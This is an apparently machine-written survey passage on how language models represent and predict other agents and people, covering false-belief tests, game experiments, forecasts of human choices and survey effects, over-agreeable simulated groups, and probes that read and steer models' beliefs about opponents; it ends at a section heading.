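# Measuring and comparing the social knowledge inside language models, and predicting how groups of AI agents behave

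## What an implicit social model is and why it might predict group behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text describes what people want, what they hide and how they follow their friends. The model's output follows similar social regularities, although nobody writes them into the program. An *implicit social model* is whatever in a language model determines what it expects of other agents and how it responds to them. ("Expect" and "believe" are shorthand for patterns in the program's output and internal numbers, and imply nothing about understanding.) Whether this is one thing or many is an open question. Implicit social models matter in practice because companies now deploy many language models to act on people's behalf, and these increasingly deal with one another. If measurements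 on one model could predict how a group of them will behave, operators could spot a bad outcome before it happened.

Baumann and Starnini (2026) study a simple case in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They prompt a language model to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. The model sees a post and the number of followed accounts that support it (*m* out of *k*), then answers with one word, YES or NO, whether to reshare it. Each YES raises the count that connected accounts see, and some of them then answer YES too. In a network of a thousand such accounts, the post may stall near its starting points or reach nearly everyone, without any single account choosing the outcome.

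Each account is an *agent*, a language model set up to take actions repeatedly, with instructions and often with memory and tools. The surrounding software writes the prompts, carries out the chosen actions and feeds the results back. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "agent" only for systems that plan, act and observe in a loop. The resharing accounts barely qualify by that standard, since they keep no memory and make no plans. Their simplicity makes a complete measurement possible, but the findings may not carry over to more complex agents.

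### Expectations, beliefs and responses

"Social knowledge" could mean three things in the resharing case. The first is the model's general expectations about people, which a researcher could elicit by asking how many of a hundred typical users would reshare the post after one of three friends had done so. The second is any beliefs the model may have about a particular agent in the situation, such as that one contact reshares everything or that another has not yet seen a correction. The third is the model's own tendency to respond, which is the probability that it answers YES.

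Baumann and Starnini measured only the tendency to respond. When one of three contacts had shared the post, the probability of YES was 0.82 for a post asserting everybody's right to own a gun, and at most 0.23 for each of three other political posts. It is unclear from these figures whether the model expects gun-rights posts to be popular or simply tends to answer YES to that wording.

The three need not agree. A model could, without contradiction, forecast correctly that most people would hold back and still answer YES because the prompt told it to maximise engagement. Disagreement is a problem when a belief about another agent ought to guide the action and does not. Van Duijn and colleagues repeat an example from Riemer and colleagues, in which a rock-paper-scissors player correctly predicts that an opponent will always play rock but keeps playing scissors. Psychologists call the capacity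 to attribute beliefs and desires to others *theory of mind*. Riemer and colleagues divide it into two kinds, and *DialToM* (2026), a test built on dialogues, adopts their definitions. *Literal* theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, and *functional* theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them rationally.

Recent models still show the gap. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must coordinate inside a simulated environment, tested seven frontier models on its hard tasks. They averaged 45% on questions about who believed what, but 0% on completing the tasks reproducibly. Results on single attempts were only slightly better, with Gemini-Pro averaging 63.3% on the belief questions and 6.7% on the tasks. Part of this gap surely reflects the extra difficulty of acting. An agent must also work out when to communicate and whom to inform, so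 a failure does not prove that it ignored a belief it had. Still, a forecast of the models' behaviour based on their question scores would have been badly wrong.

### The false-belief task

The classic test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs uses a situation in which that person believes something false. Suppose Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard, and she moves it to a green one while he is at the playground. To answer correctly that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard when he comes home, one has to separate what he believes from what is true. When Wimmer and Perner gave children a version of this test in 1983, none of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

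Language models can pass this test too, but as van Duijn and colleagues explain, a pass proves little because the story and its answer are all over the internet, and so very probably in the training text. In several studies, models did much worse after small changes that altered the story's logic but left it looking much the same, such as giving the cupboards transparent doors. A good test therefore needs new stories and a control. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) uses both. In one of its stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out running. In a control story, a printed bus timetable goes out of date when the agency changes the route. Answering questions about either story requires keeping an outdated record separate from the facts, but only Tom's record is in somebody's mind. A model that handles the two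 in the same way may be good at tracking outdated information without having any ability specific to reasoning about people.

### Looking inside the model

A researcher can examine a language model's computation instead of asking it a question. The model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or word fragments, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often thousands long, called *activations*. Researchers can record the activations for Tom's story and for the timetable and compare them. They can train a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to read a given fact from the activations, such as which strategy an opponent is playing. They can also change the activations and see whether the model's answer changes. An estimate that a probe can decode is an *internal belief*, and the model's output when someone asks for the same estimate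 is its *verbal report*. The two may not match, and neither necessarily determines what the model does.

This work requires access to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Outsiders have that access only for *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. So independent researchers can look inside models that are somewhat out of date, but can judge the newest closed models only by their behaviour.

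### Games as a measuring instrument

Much of the behavioural work uses small games, because a game fixes exactly what each player stands to gain. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives their points for each combination.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
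| A defects | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for B, so two players who each look after themselves end with 1 point each when they could have had 3. A game like this, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does, is a *social dilemma*. Mutual defection here is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not one, since either player could move from 3 points to 5 by defecting.

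In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player doesn't need to predict the other player, because defection is best whatever the other does. A choice to cooperate is better evidence of the player's own tendencies than of its forecasts. Forecasts matter again in repeated rounds, since a defection today may provoke one tomorrow. They also matter in coordination games such as Bach or Stravinsky, where two players want to attend the same concert but disagree on which. Attending either concert together is a Nash equilibrium, so each player's best choice depends on what the other will do. People who play this game many times usually settle into taking turns. In experiments by Akata and colleagues that van Duijn and colleagues describe, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round, yet it correctly predicted a partner who alternated when asked to do so. Asking for that prediction before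 each move improved its coordination significantly, which suggests that GPT-4 already had the information but didn't use it under the ordinary prompt.

### Why measure one agent to predict many

Testing a whole group of agents in advance is hard, partly because there are so many possible arrangements. Ten agents can take turns in more than three million different orders, and the order can matter a great deal. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) found that approval rates in a system built on one small model, Llama 3B, varied by up to 59 percentage points when the same agents took their turns in a different order. A test of one order would have missed most of that range. The group also may not exist yet, or may have no single owner. Reid and colleagues expect agents to deal increasingly with agents from other organisations, some of them unknown, and no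 tester can assemble those beforehand.

A single agent is much easier to study than a single person. Baumann and Starnini queried their agents 200 times for every combination of post, *m* and *k*, which keeps the standard error of each estimated probability at or below 0.035. Covering agents with up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post. A person asked the same question 200 times would not give 200 independent answers, and people may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it. An agent without memory responds to the same prompt with the same probabilities in both places.

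If we measure the wrong thing in a single agent, we learn almost nothing about the group. Tiberio Caetano, chief scientist of the Gradient Institute, said on a page of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found groups that developed a shared bias although their members looked unbiased when tested alone.

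A toy example based on the threshold models that the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed in 1978 shows why predicting a group's behaviour can require knowing how its members respond to one another. Suppose ten agents can all see one another, and each shares a post once a certain number of the others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The agent with threshold 0 shares first, which prompts the agent with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, until all ten have shared. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, the first agent still shares, but no one else does, because every other agent needs to see at least two shares. Testing each agent in isolation would find one sharer in both groups, whereas measuring how each agent responds to others would let a tester predict both outcomes exactly.

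Researchers therefore have reason to measure how models respond to other agents, and then to work out what group behaviour those responses produce. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue for this on safety grounds in *Agentic Microphysics*. Listing possible group failures, or simulating them, does not identify which local conditions are enough to produce them. Once researchers know the conditions, designers can often change them, because whoever builds the system decides which agents see what, and in which order.

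### Social world models, built and emergent

Researchers often discuss these matters under the name *social world model*, which has at least two uses. The name comes from *world model* in artificial intelligence research, which a 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber used for a component that predicts how an environment will change, so that an agent can plan. Most such components cover only physical surroundings. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) explains why other people are harder to model: nobody can observe another's mental state directly, beliefs about a social situation affect that situation, and shared norms partly govern what happens next. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) had already proposed giving language models explicit models of other agents.

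In the first use, then, a social world model is a structure that researchers build for a language model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, define it by two predictions. Let $S_t$ be the state of the social situation at time $t$, $a_t^i$ the action of agent $i$, and $A_t^{-i}$ the actions of everyone else. The model computes

$$p(A_t^{-i} \mid S_t) \quad \text{and} \quad p(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t^{-i}, a_t^i),$$

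that is, what the others will do now, and what the situation will be once everyone has acted. To write down $S_t$ they devised a format called S³AP. For each moment of a story it records the state of the surroundings and what each agent observes, does, and believes or wants. One language model turns the story into this record, and another answers questions with both story and record in front of it.

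The record helped in 30 of 35 pairings of model and benchmark. On ParaToMi, a set of reworded false-belief stories, OpenAI's o1 model went from 83.5% correct to 94.3% when it used records written by the smaller o3-mini. These records helped o1 more than its own did, even though o3-mini answers such questions less accurately. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that describing a social situation and reasoning about it are partly separate abilities. They also examined 64 failures in which o1 both wrote the record and answered the question, and about four in five came from a faulty record. In simulated conversations, they had agents predict the next social state before acting. Most scores rose, by up to 18%, but some stayed the same or fell.

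Other papers use the name "social world model" for different things. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) turns interactions into structured records that can serve as training data. *Building Social World Model with Large Language Models* describes a system that forecasts how public beliefs, as reflected in prediction-market prices, shift after events.

The second use is closer to the implicit social model, a structure that nobody built and that training may have produced. The two uses overlap, though, because Zhou and colleagues have a language model fill in their two probabilities instead of learning them as a separate model. The built structure therefore draws on whatever the language model already contains. It is easy to read because it is written in words, but it does not show how the same language model handles other agents when no one asks it to fill in that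 structure.

An emergent social model may not exist as a single structure. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether a language model uses the same machinery to reason about minds and to work out what speakers mean, or separate machinery for each. They found what they call suggestive evidence for shared machinery, but warned that the truth probably lies on a continuum and that simple heuristics may account for some of the models' performance. Some behaviour also fits a collection of habits tied to particular wordings. In one comparison that van Duijn and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5's play in games depended heavily on framing, such as whether the prompt presented the other player as a diplomatic counterpart or a casual friend.

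Group behaviour can be predicted without a unified social model, but this takes more measurement. Baumann and Starnini's forecasts need only the probability of YES at each *m* and *k*, whatever produces it. But the two researchers measured one model with one prompt and four posts, and the gun-rights post drew a very different response from the other three when an agent had few contacts. If a single mechanism produced all four responses, a researcher who understood it might be able to predict the response to a fifth post. Otherwise, the researcher would have to run another two million queries to measure that response.

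## Testing what models expect of people against what people do

The simplest way to find out what a model expects of people is to ask it to predict something they have already done. Gambles suit this test because researchers have recorded human choices for thousands of them and a standard calculation shows which option pays more on average.

Suppose someone can take 5 dollars for certain, or a 50% chance of 12 dollars and otherwise nothing. The gamble's *expected value*, the sum of its payoffs with each multiplied by its probability, is

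$$0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 0 = 6$$

dollars, so a person who cared only about the average payoff would always gamble. Suppose also that 60 people out of 100 take the 5 dollars anyway. A model that predicts the gamble for all 100 is wrong about those 60. One such miss could be a fluke. But if the model's predictions follow expected value across thousands of gambles, much more closely than people's choices do, then it expects people to be more rational than they are. "Rational" has a narrow meaning here. There is nothing foolish about preferring a certain 5 dollars, and the calculation ignores how much anyone dislikes ending up with nothing.

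### Predicting choices between gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, ran this test on choices13k, a dataset of 13,006 problems. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. The researchers kept the 9,831 problems that showed the probabilities and gave participants feedback. They tested five models from 2024, which are now several generations old. They asked most of the models for an immediate answer and, separately, for an answer after step-by-step reasoning. They correlated the models' predictions with the human choices and with expected value. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers line up perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

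| Model | With human choices, answering at once | With human choices, after reasoning | With expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not run | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value, and every model that reasoned before answering predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did. The two GPT-4 models overestimated people's rationality the most. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's correlation with expected value from 0.28 to 0.94, while its correlation with human choices rose much less. Answering immediately did not produce good predictions of people's choices either. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers, and the best fit was a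 mixture in which the model treats people as roughly rational most of the time but ignores the probabilities altogether in a minority of cases.

Part of the mismatch comes from how the question was asked. After reasoning, a model almost always gave the same answer to the same gamble, so it predicted that either everyone or no one would choose a given option, whereas real people were divided. Liu and colleagues also asked what percentage of people would choose each option, which allowed for a split. With this question, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value fell to 0.85, still far above the human figure.

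The wording of the prompt is a more serious worry. It described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to calculate. The person in the prompt would also receive 10% of the reward as a bonus, or no bonus if the reward was negative. Someone playing for that bonus has good reason to ignore the size of a possible loss, so expected value is not always the right standard, even for a perfectly calculating player. The study therefore shows what these models predict when people are described this way, and a less leading description might have produced different predictions.

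One variation suggests that the models could have predicted less rational choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what a monkey would choose, its reasoned answers had a correlation of 0.63 with real human choices, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when they asked about men and women of various ages. GPT-4o predicted somewhat less rational choices for the monkey than for people, and these were closer to how people behave.

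The models also chose rationally when Liu and colleagues told them to choose for themselves. GPT-4o's own reasoned choices correlated at 0.93 with expected value, about the same as its predictions for others. These results don't show whether GPT-4o represents people inaccurately or just works out the better gamble and gives that answer whoever the question is about.

### Inferring what someone wants

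Prediction runs from a person's preferences to their choices. People also reason in the other direction, working out from a choice what somebody must like. Psychologists often describe this with a model in which a person picks option $j$ with probability

$$p(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}},$$

where $U_j$ is the total value of the items in that option. The chooser usually takes the better option but sometimes slips. An observer can then use Bayes' rule, which updates a belief according to how well each possibility explains the evidence.

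Suppose a stranger chooses a bag with one black candy over a bag with a red and a blue one. The red and blue candies are worth 0.5 each to the stranger, and the black candy is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5. The formula gives a 73% chance of this choice if the black candy is worth 2, and a 38% chance if it is worth 0.5. The probability that the stranger especially likes black candy therefore rises from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.38), or about 66%. If the bag with the black candy had been the only option, the probability would have stayed at 50%.

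In an experiment by Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 choices of this kind by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular item. Their rankings correlated at 0.98 with the best rational models. Liu and colleagues gave language models all 1,081 pairs of these choices and built rankings from the answers. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement with the human rankings was 0.66 for Llama-3-8B, 0.92 for both Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Opus, 0.95 for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.97 for GPT-4o. In a harder version that replaced the candies with electric shocks, GPT-4o agreed with people at 0.87 but with the closest rational model at 0.74. So where people's inferences differed from those of the rational models, GPT-4o's tended to differ in the same way.

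Much like people, the models thus interpret other people's choices as more rational than they are. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why simulated people can seem lifelike to a human judge and still choose differently from real people. If they are right, asking people whether a simulation looks human is a poor test of whether it behaves like real people. The evidence is stronger for how the models interpret choices than for how they predict them, because the study had no human forecasts about the gambles to compare with the models' forecasts. However, earlier research by Faro and Rottenstreich found that people predict others to be closer to indifferent about risk than they are, which fits the same account.

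### Expecting too much reasoning from an opponent

A mistaken assumption of rationality costs more when the other person's choice affects one's own payoff. The standard illustration is a number-guessing game, sometimes called a beauty contest. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others have already worked that out, the best guess is 22, and if they have worked that out too, it is 15. After $k$ steps of this reasoning the best guess is

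$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k,$$

which shrinks towards 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

Most people stop after a step or two. If a group of them averages 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who guessed 0 because they assumed everyone reasons without limit would do badly. A language model that made the same assumption here as it did about the gambles would be likely to guess too low. But that guess could be right if the model were playing against copies of itself, since they might all reason their way to 0 too. Testing a model's expectations against human data is therefore not enough to establish how well it will predict the agents it meets.

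Games also offer some evidence that a model's expectations of people can be corrected. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton built agents that combine a language model with instructions drawn from social theory and data on how people played a few related "seed" games. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Pathbreaking paper on AI simulations of human behavior* (2025), the researchers drew 1,500 new games at random from a larger population and registered the experiments in advance. On average, the agents predicted human play better than equilibrium theory did, and better than similar agents without the added instructions and data.

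### Predicting the results of experiments

Another way to test models is to have them predict how people's answers change when they read something. In a survey experiment, researchers show a message to one random group and not to another, and the difference between the groups' average answers is the *treatment effect*. In a large test of this kind, published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered, nationally representative experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of varied Americans along with the original messages and questions, had it answer as each person would, and computed the effects from the simulated answers.

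GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. The preprint by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, covered a slightly different set of 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85. Because GPT-4 could have seen the results during training, they
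also looked separately at unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, and found a correlation of 0.90. In the published version, accuracy also stayed high for studies that appeared after the model's training data ended, and prominent open-weight models did well too. Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, but they were also lower for experts who forecast the same results.

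The model was much worse at predicting the size of effects. The economist Steve Bickley, writing about the *Nature* paper, notes that the model predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. A correlation cannot detect this error. If three messages really shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1. Those predictions would help someone choose the best of the three messages, but they could badly mislead someone deciding whether any of them was worth paying for. Halving every prediction would help only if the model exaggerated by about the same factor on every topic.

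These results conflict with the gambling study less than they seem to. Each gamble tests the level of people's choices, while a treatment effect is a difference between two groups. If a model overstates support for a policy by ten points in both groups, subtracting one group's average from the other's removes the error.

Averages hide errors about individuals in a similar way. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 50 people in 100 to 54, because 12 people start supporting it and 8 stop. A model that predicts 4 new supporters and no losses gets the average effect exactly right but misses at least 16 of the 20 people who changed their minds. Predicting which kinds of people respond most is also harder than predicting the average effect. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects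 but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on some other factor. Bickley adds that accuracy in the *Nature* study was somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

Some models predict what people do far better than others. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked two older models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, close to the 0.87 of 119 human experts, but those of GPT-3.5, the previous generation, had a correlation of only 0.07. These figures come from a single experiment.

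### Simulating one person at a time

A researcher has to match each simulated person with a real one to see how far the averages mislead. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, did this with 391 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement on a five-step scale, read three Reddit comments about it, and rated their agreement again. The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Six models then simulated each participant from a prompt containing the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first rating, plus the comments that person had read.

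| Model | Average of human rating minus simulated rating | Average size of error, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

GPT-5 Mini came closest to the human average but had the second-largest errors about individuals, because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Comparing only averages would have ranked it first. Only Llama-3.3-70B showed a statistically reliable lean in one direction. Neither size nor general ability predicted the models' ranking well. Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, did no worse than Claude Opus 4.6, and Qwen3-32B beat a Llama model with more than twice as many parameters. Within a single family, however, larger models made smaller errors.

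All six models revised ratings differently from people. People often kept their first rating, but when they changed it, they tended to change it by more. The models made small changes more often, and overall they placed too many people in the neutral middle and too few at the extremes. They were also poor at predicting which comments people would find convincing. Participants disagreed considerably, with some ranking a comment first and others ranking it last, while each model's rankings were much more uniform across the people it simulated.

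That uniformity might help explain the exaggerated effects in the survey experiments. If real readers disagree about what is persuasive, their shifts partly cancel out, whereas simulated readers who all respond to the same argument shift together. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, and Pohl and colleagues used different models and a different task from the *Nature* study.

The models needed a person's real first rating to predict the later ones. When they had to invent it from the person's demographics and personality, they got both the first and later ratings wrong. The personal details made no consistent difference to accuracy. Relying on a real first rating is a problem for simulations of online debate that run for many rounds, because each round starts from the output of the last. Even if a simulation begins with real opinions, small errors can move it away from them, so that later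 rounds start from the sort of invented opinions that led the models to fail. Pohl and colleagues call this risk *simulation drift*.

Studies of "digital twins", models given a particular person's details and meant to answer as that person would, give similar grounds for caution. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which the twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they copied. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions.

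### Training on human answers

One way to correct a model's wrong expectations of people is *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on a chosen set of examples. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled 2.9 million individual answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and fine-tuned open-weight models on them. On studies the model had never seen, their best version, built on Qwen2.5-14B, came 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than the original model did. The conference version of the paper reports 36%.

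This is a real improvement in resemblance, but a model can reproduce the spread of people's answers without predicting what will change them. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point in its title, and *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) supports it for trials that recorded verified behavior. The researchers fine-tuned models on data from a trial's pilot and used them to generate extra participants. Across all eight comparisons between treatments, the effects among the synthetic participants followed those in the pilot. If a small pilot overstates an effect by chance, such participants will repeat the error while making the sample look bigger. They add no information about the size of the effect, which the trial is meant to measure.

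In that study, GPT-4o reproduced a published estimate from Sweden, and Qwen3 32B agreed fully with the findings of a trial in Ghana. These apparent successes are hard to interpret because either model may have been trained on the published papers. OLMo 2 allows a cleaner check because its developers have released its training data, which include the Swedish paper but not the Ghanaian one. Fine-tuned OLMo 2 models brought no detectable gain on the Ghanaian trial, but the human estimates were imprecise, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. Registering a model's predictions before a trial begins would be a better test.

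### Simulated groups that agree too much

All of these tests examine one simulated person at a time. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, put several simulated people in a chatroom and compared their conversations with records of human chats. They used eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families, gave each agent a social role, and set topics ranging from random keywords to formal debates.

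The simulated conversations were more positive in tone and more repetitive than the human ones, and they grew more repetitive as they went on. Consecutive messages were most similar in debates, where one might expect the sharpest disagreement. The agents also stayed on early subjects for longer than people did. In one example, an agent mentioned a park in the first message, and the others talked about picnics and relaxing there without ever suggesting another place. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model repeated themselves a little less than the other models, though still more than people, and stuck less closely to the opening subject.

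When the models invented the roles themselves, they also overrepresented professionals, who make up 10.4% of the world's workforce but held between 26.6% (DeepSeek's reasoning model) and 62.2% (Llama 4) of the invented roles. Farm, fishery and elementary workers make up about 40% of the real workforce but never held more than 6.4% of the roles. This comparison probably overstates the distortion, because real chatrooms do not draw evenly on the world's workforce either. Bian and colleagues found a likely source of this imbalance in books, where professionals account for 52.2% of all mentions of occupations and farm, fishery and elementary workers for 1.7%. They suggest that the pleasant tone comes from the data that developers use to train models towards answers people prefer, which are skewed towards positive and repetitive text.

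The agreeableness does not have to come from what the models expect of people, since a model's forecasts can differ from its own responses. Whatever the cause, it distorts the results for a social scientist who wants to study human groups. The result also matters to a company that runs a group of agents, because those agents may actually settle on whatever the first speaker raised.

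## Reading a model's beliefs about other players, and whether it acts on them

A model starts a game with expectations about people in general, but it can then learn about its particular opponent. After ten rounds, for example, it may have learned that the opponent nearly always makes the same choice. Researchers set the opponent's strategy, so they know the right answer and can check separately whether the model has learned this pattern, whether it reports the pattern when asked, and whether it uses it in its next move.

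### How to train and test a probe

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had language models play a simple repeated game in which both players choose A or B at the same time. The prompt lists the payoffs and all past moves but not the opponent's strategy, which is a fixed probability of choosing A. The probe must recover this probability.

The researchers generated 4,000 of these games with random payoffs, random strategies and histories of up to 30 rounds. They gave each prompt to the model and recorded its activations at the last token, just before it named its next move. Whatever the model uses to choose the move has to be available at that point. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy is

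$$\hat{b} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + c),$$

where softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only the weights $W$ and the constants $c$, and the language model itself stays the same.

The researchers trained the probe on 65% of the games, used 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested it on the remaining 20%. Testing on held-out games is essential because, with thousands of activations per game and only 2,600 training games, a probe could fit the training answers closely and still fail on new games. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model to write down the opponent's probabilities in the test games.

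A probe can score well on new games even if the language model has not worked out the opponent's strategy. For example, if the opponent chose A in seven of ten rounds and the activations only stored those ten moves, the probe could calculate the frequency itself by giving each move a weight of one tenth. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor directly on the payoffs, past moves and round number. They ran the check with Llama 3.1 70B, and the predictor recovered the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did. The probe's success at this task is therefore weak evidence that the model had inferred anything.

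The Nash equilibrium is a better test. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, let the model's payoffs be $a$ if both play A, $b$ if only the model does, $c$ if only the opponent does, and $d$ if neither does. Unless one of the players has a move that is always best, the opponent's equilibrium probability of playing A is

$$q = \frac{d - b}{a - b - c + d}.$$

A weighted sum of the payoffs cannot reproduce this fraction. The simple predictor did no better than chance, while the probe did clearly better, which suggests that Llama had already done part of the calculation. The same happened when the task was to identify which of two types the opponent was. This type was also hard to extract from early layers and much easier from later ones, as one would expect if the model builds up the answer while it processes the prompt.

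### From stories to games

This use of probes began with stories. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B short false-belief tasks. In one task, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the task's two versions. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained one set of probes to read whether the statement was true and another to read whether Noor believed it.

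They probed each *attention head*, a component that carries information from one token to another. Probes on many of Mistral's heads predicted whether the statement was true. Most probes predicted Noor's belief no better than random guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues then tried *steering*, which means adding a direction to the model's activations to see whether the output changes. They took the direction from a probe trained on both beliefs at once, so that it pointed towards "the character believes this, but it is false". Steering Mistral this way raised its accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, but lowered it on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. Steering in a random direction made almost no difference.

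Steering changed both models' answers, but only Mistral became much better at telling the two kinds of story apart, which requires answering both versions correctly. Mistral did so 58% of the time with steering, up from 31%, while DeepSeek went from 37% to 38%. DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs but fell on true ones, so steering seems mainly to have made it more likely to answer that the character was mistaken.

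Sobotka and colleagues made the model a player in three games, so they could compare its beliefs with its actions. A story like Noor's doesn't allow this comparison, because the model has no move to make. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, which are all open-weight models. Besides the game with two moves, the models played a version of Kuhn poker, in which three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet on who has the highest. They also played The Chameleon, in which everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who the chameleon is.

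The researchers compared internal beliefs with verbal reports on five hidden facts: the opponent's strategy, the Nash equilibrium, an opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity. The internal beliefs were more accurate on all but the secret word. That exception may only reflect a weaker method, because for the secret word the researchers checked which candidate word's representation best matched the activations instead of training a probe.

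Sobotka and colleagues use the term *observation-belief gap* for the shortfall between the hidden facts and the beliefs they could recover. The comparison between internal and verbal beliefs somewhat favours the probe, because it had thousands of correct answers to learn from and the model had none. Some of the probe's advantage could come from learning to scale its estimates correctly. Verbal reports also improved a lot when a model could reason before answering, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in an additional test. Outsiders cannot probe those two models, so nobody knows whether their internal beliefs are more accurate than their verbal reports.

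Internal beliefs became less accurate when the models had to combine several steps. Probes of the larger models identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the prompt gave one strategy for each of two possible types. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type also played differently in "blue" and "red" rounds. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so that the model had to derive the strategies itself, accuracy was sometimes close to the 50% expected by chance. A more flexible, nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the linear probe's simplicity does not fully explain the decline.

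Llama's belief updates also became less accurate over a long game. Suppose that one type of opponent plays A with probability 0.28 and the other with probability 0.63. By Bayes' rule, seeing one A should raise the probability of the second type from 50% to about 69%. Sobotka and colleagues compared the change in the decoded belief after each move with this ideal change. Llama's changes were about the right size in the early rounds but later became too small. The correlation between actual and ideal changes fell below half its initial value by round 10, and by turn 3 in the other two games. Llama's verbal reports followed the ideal changes less closely than its decoded beliefs did at the start, and they also got worse. A short test could therefore overstate how well an agent will adapt in a longer game.

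### A correct belief and the wrong move

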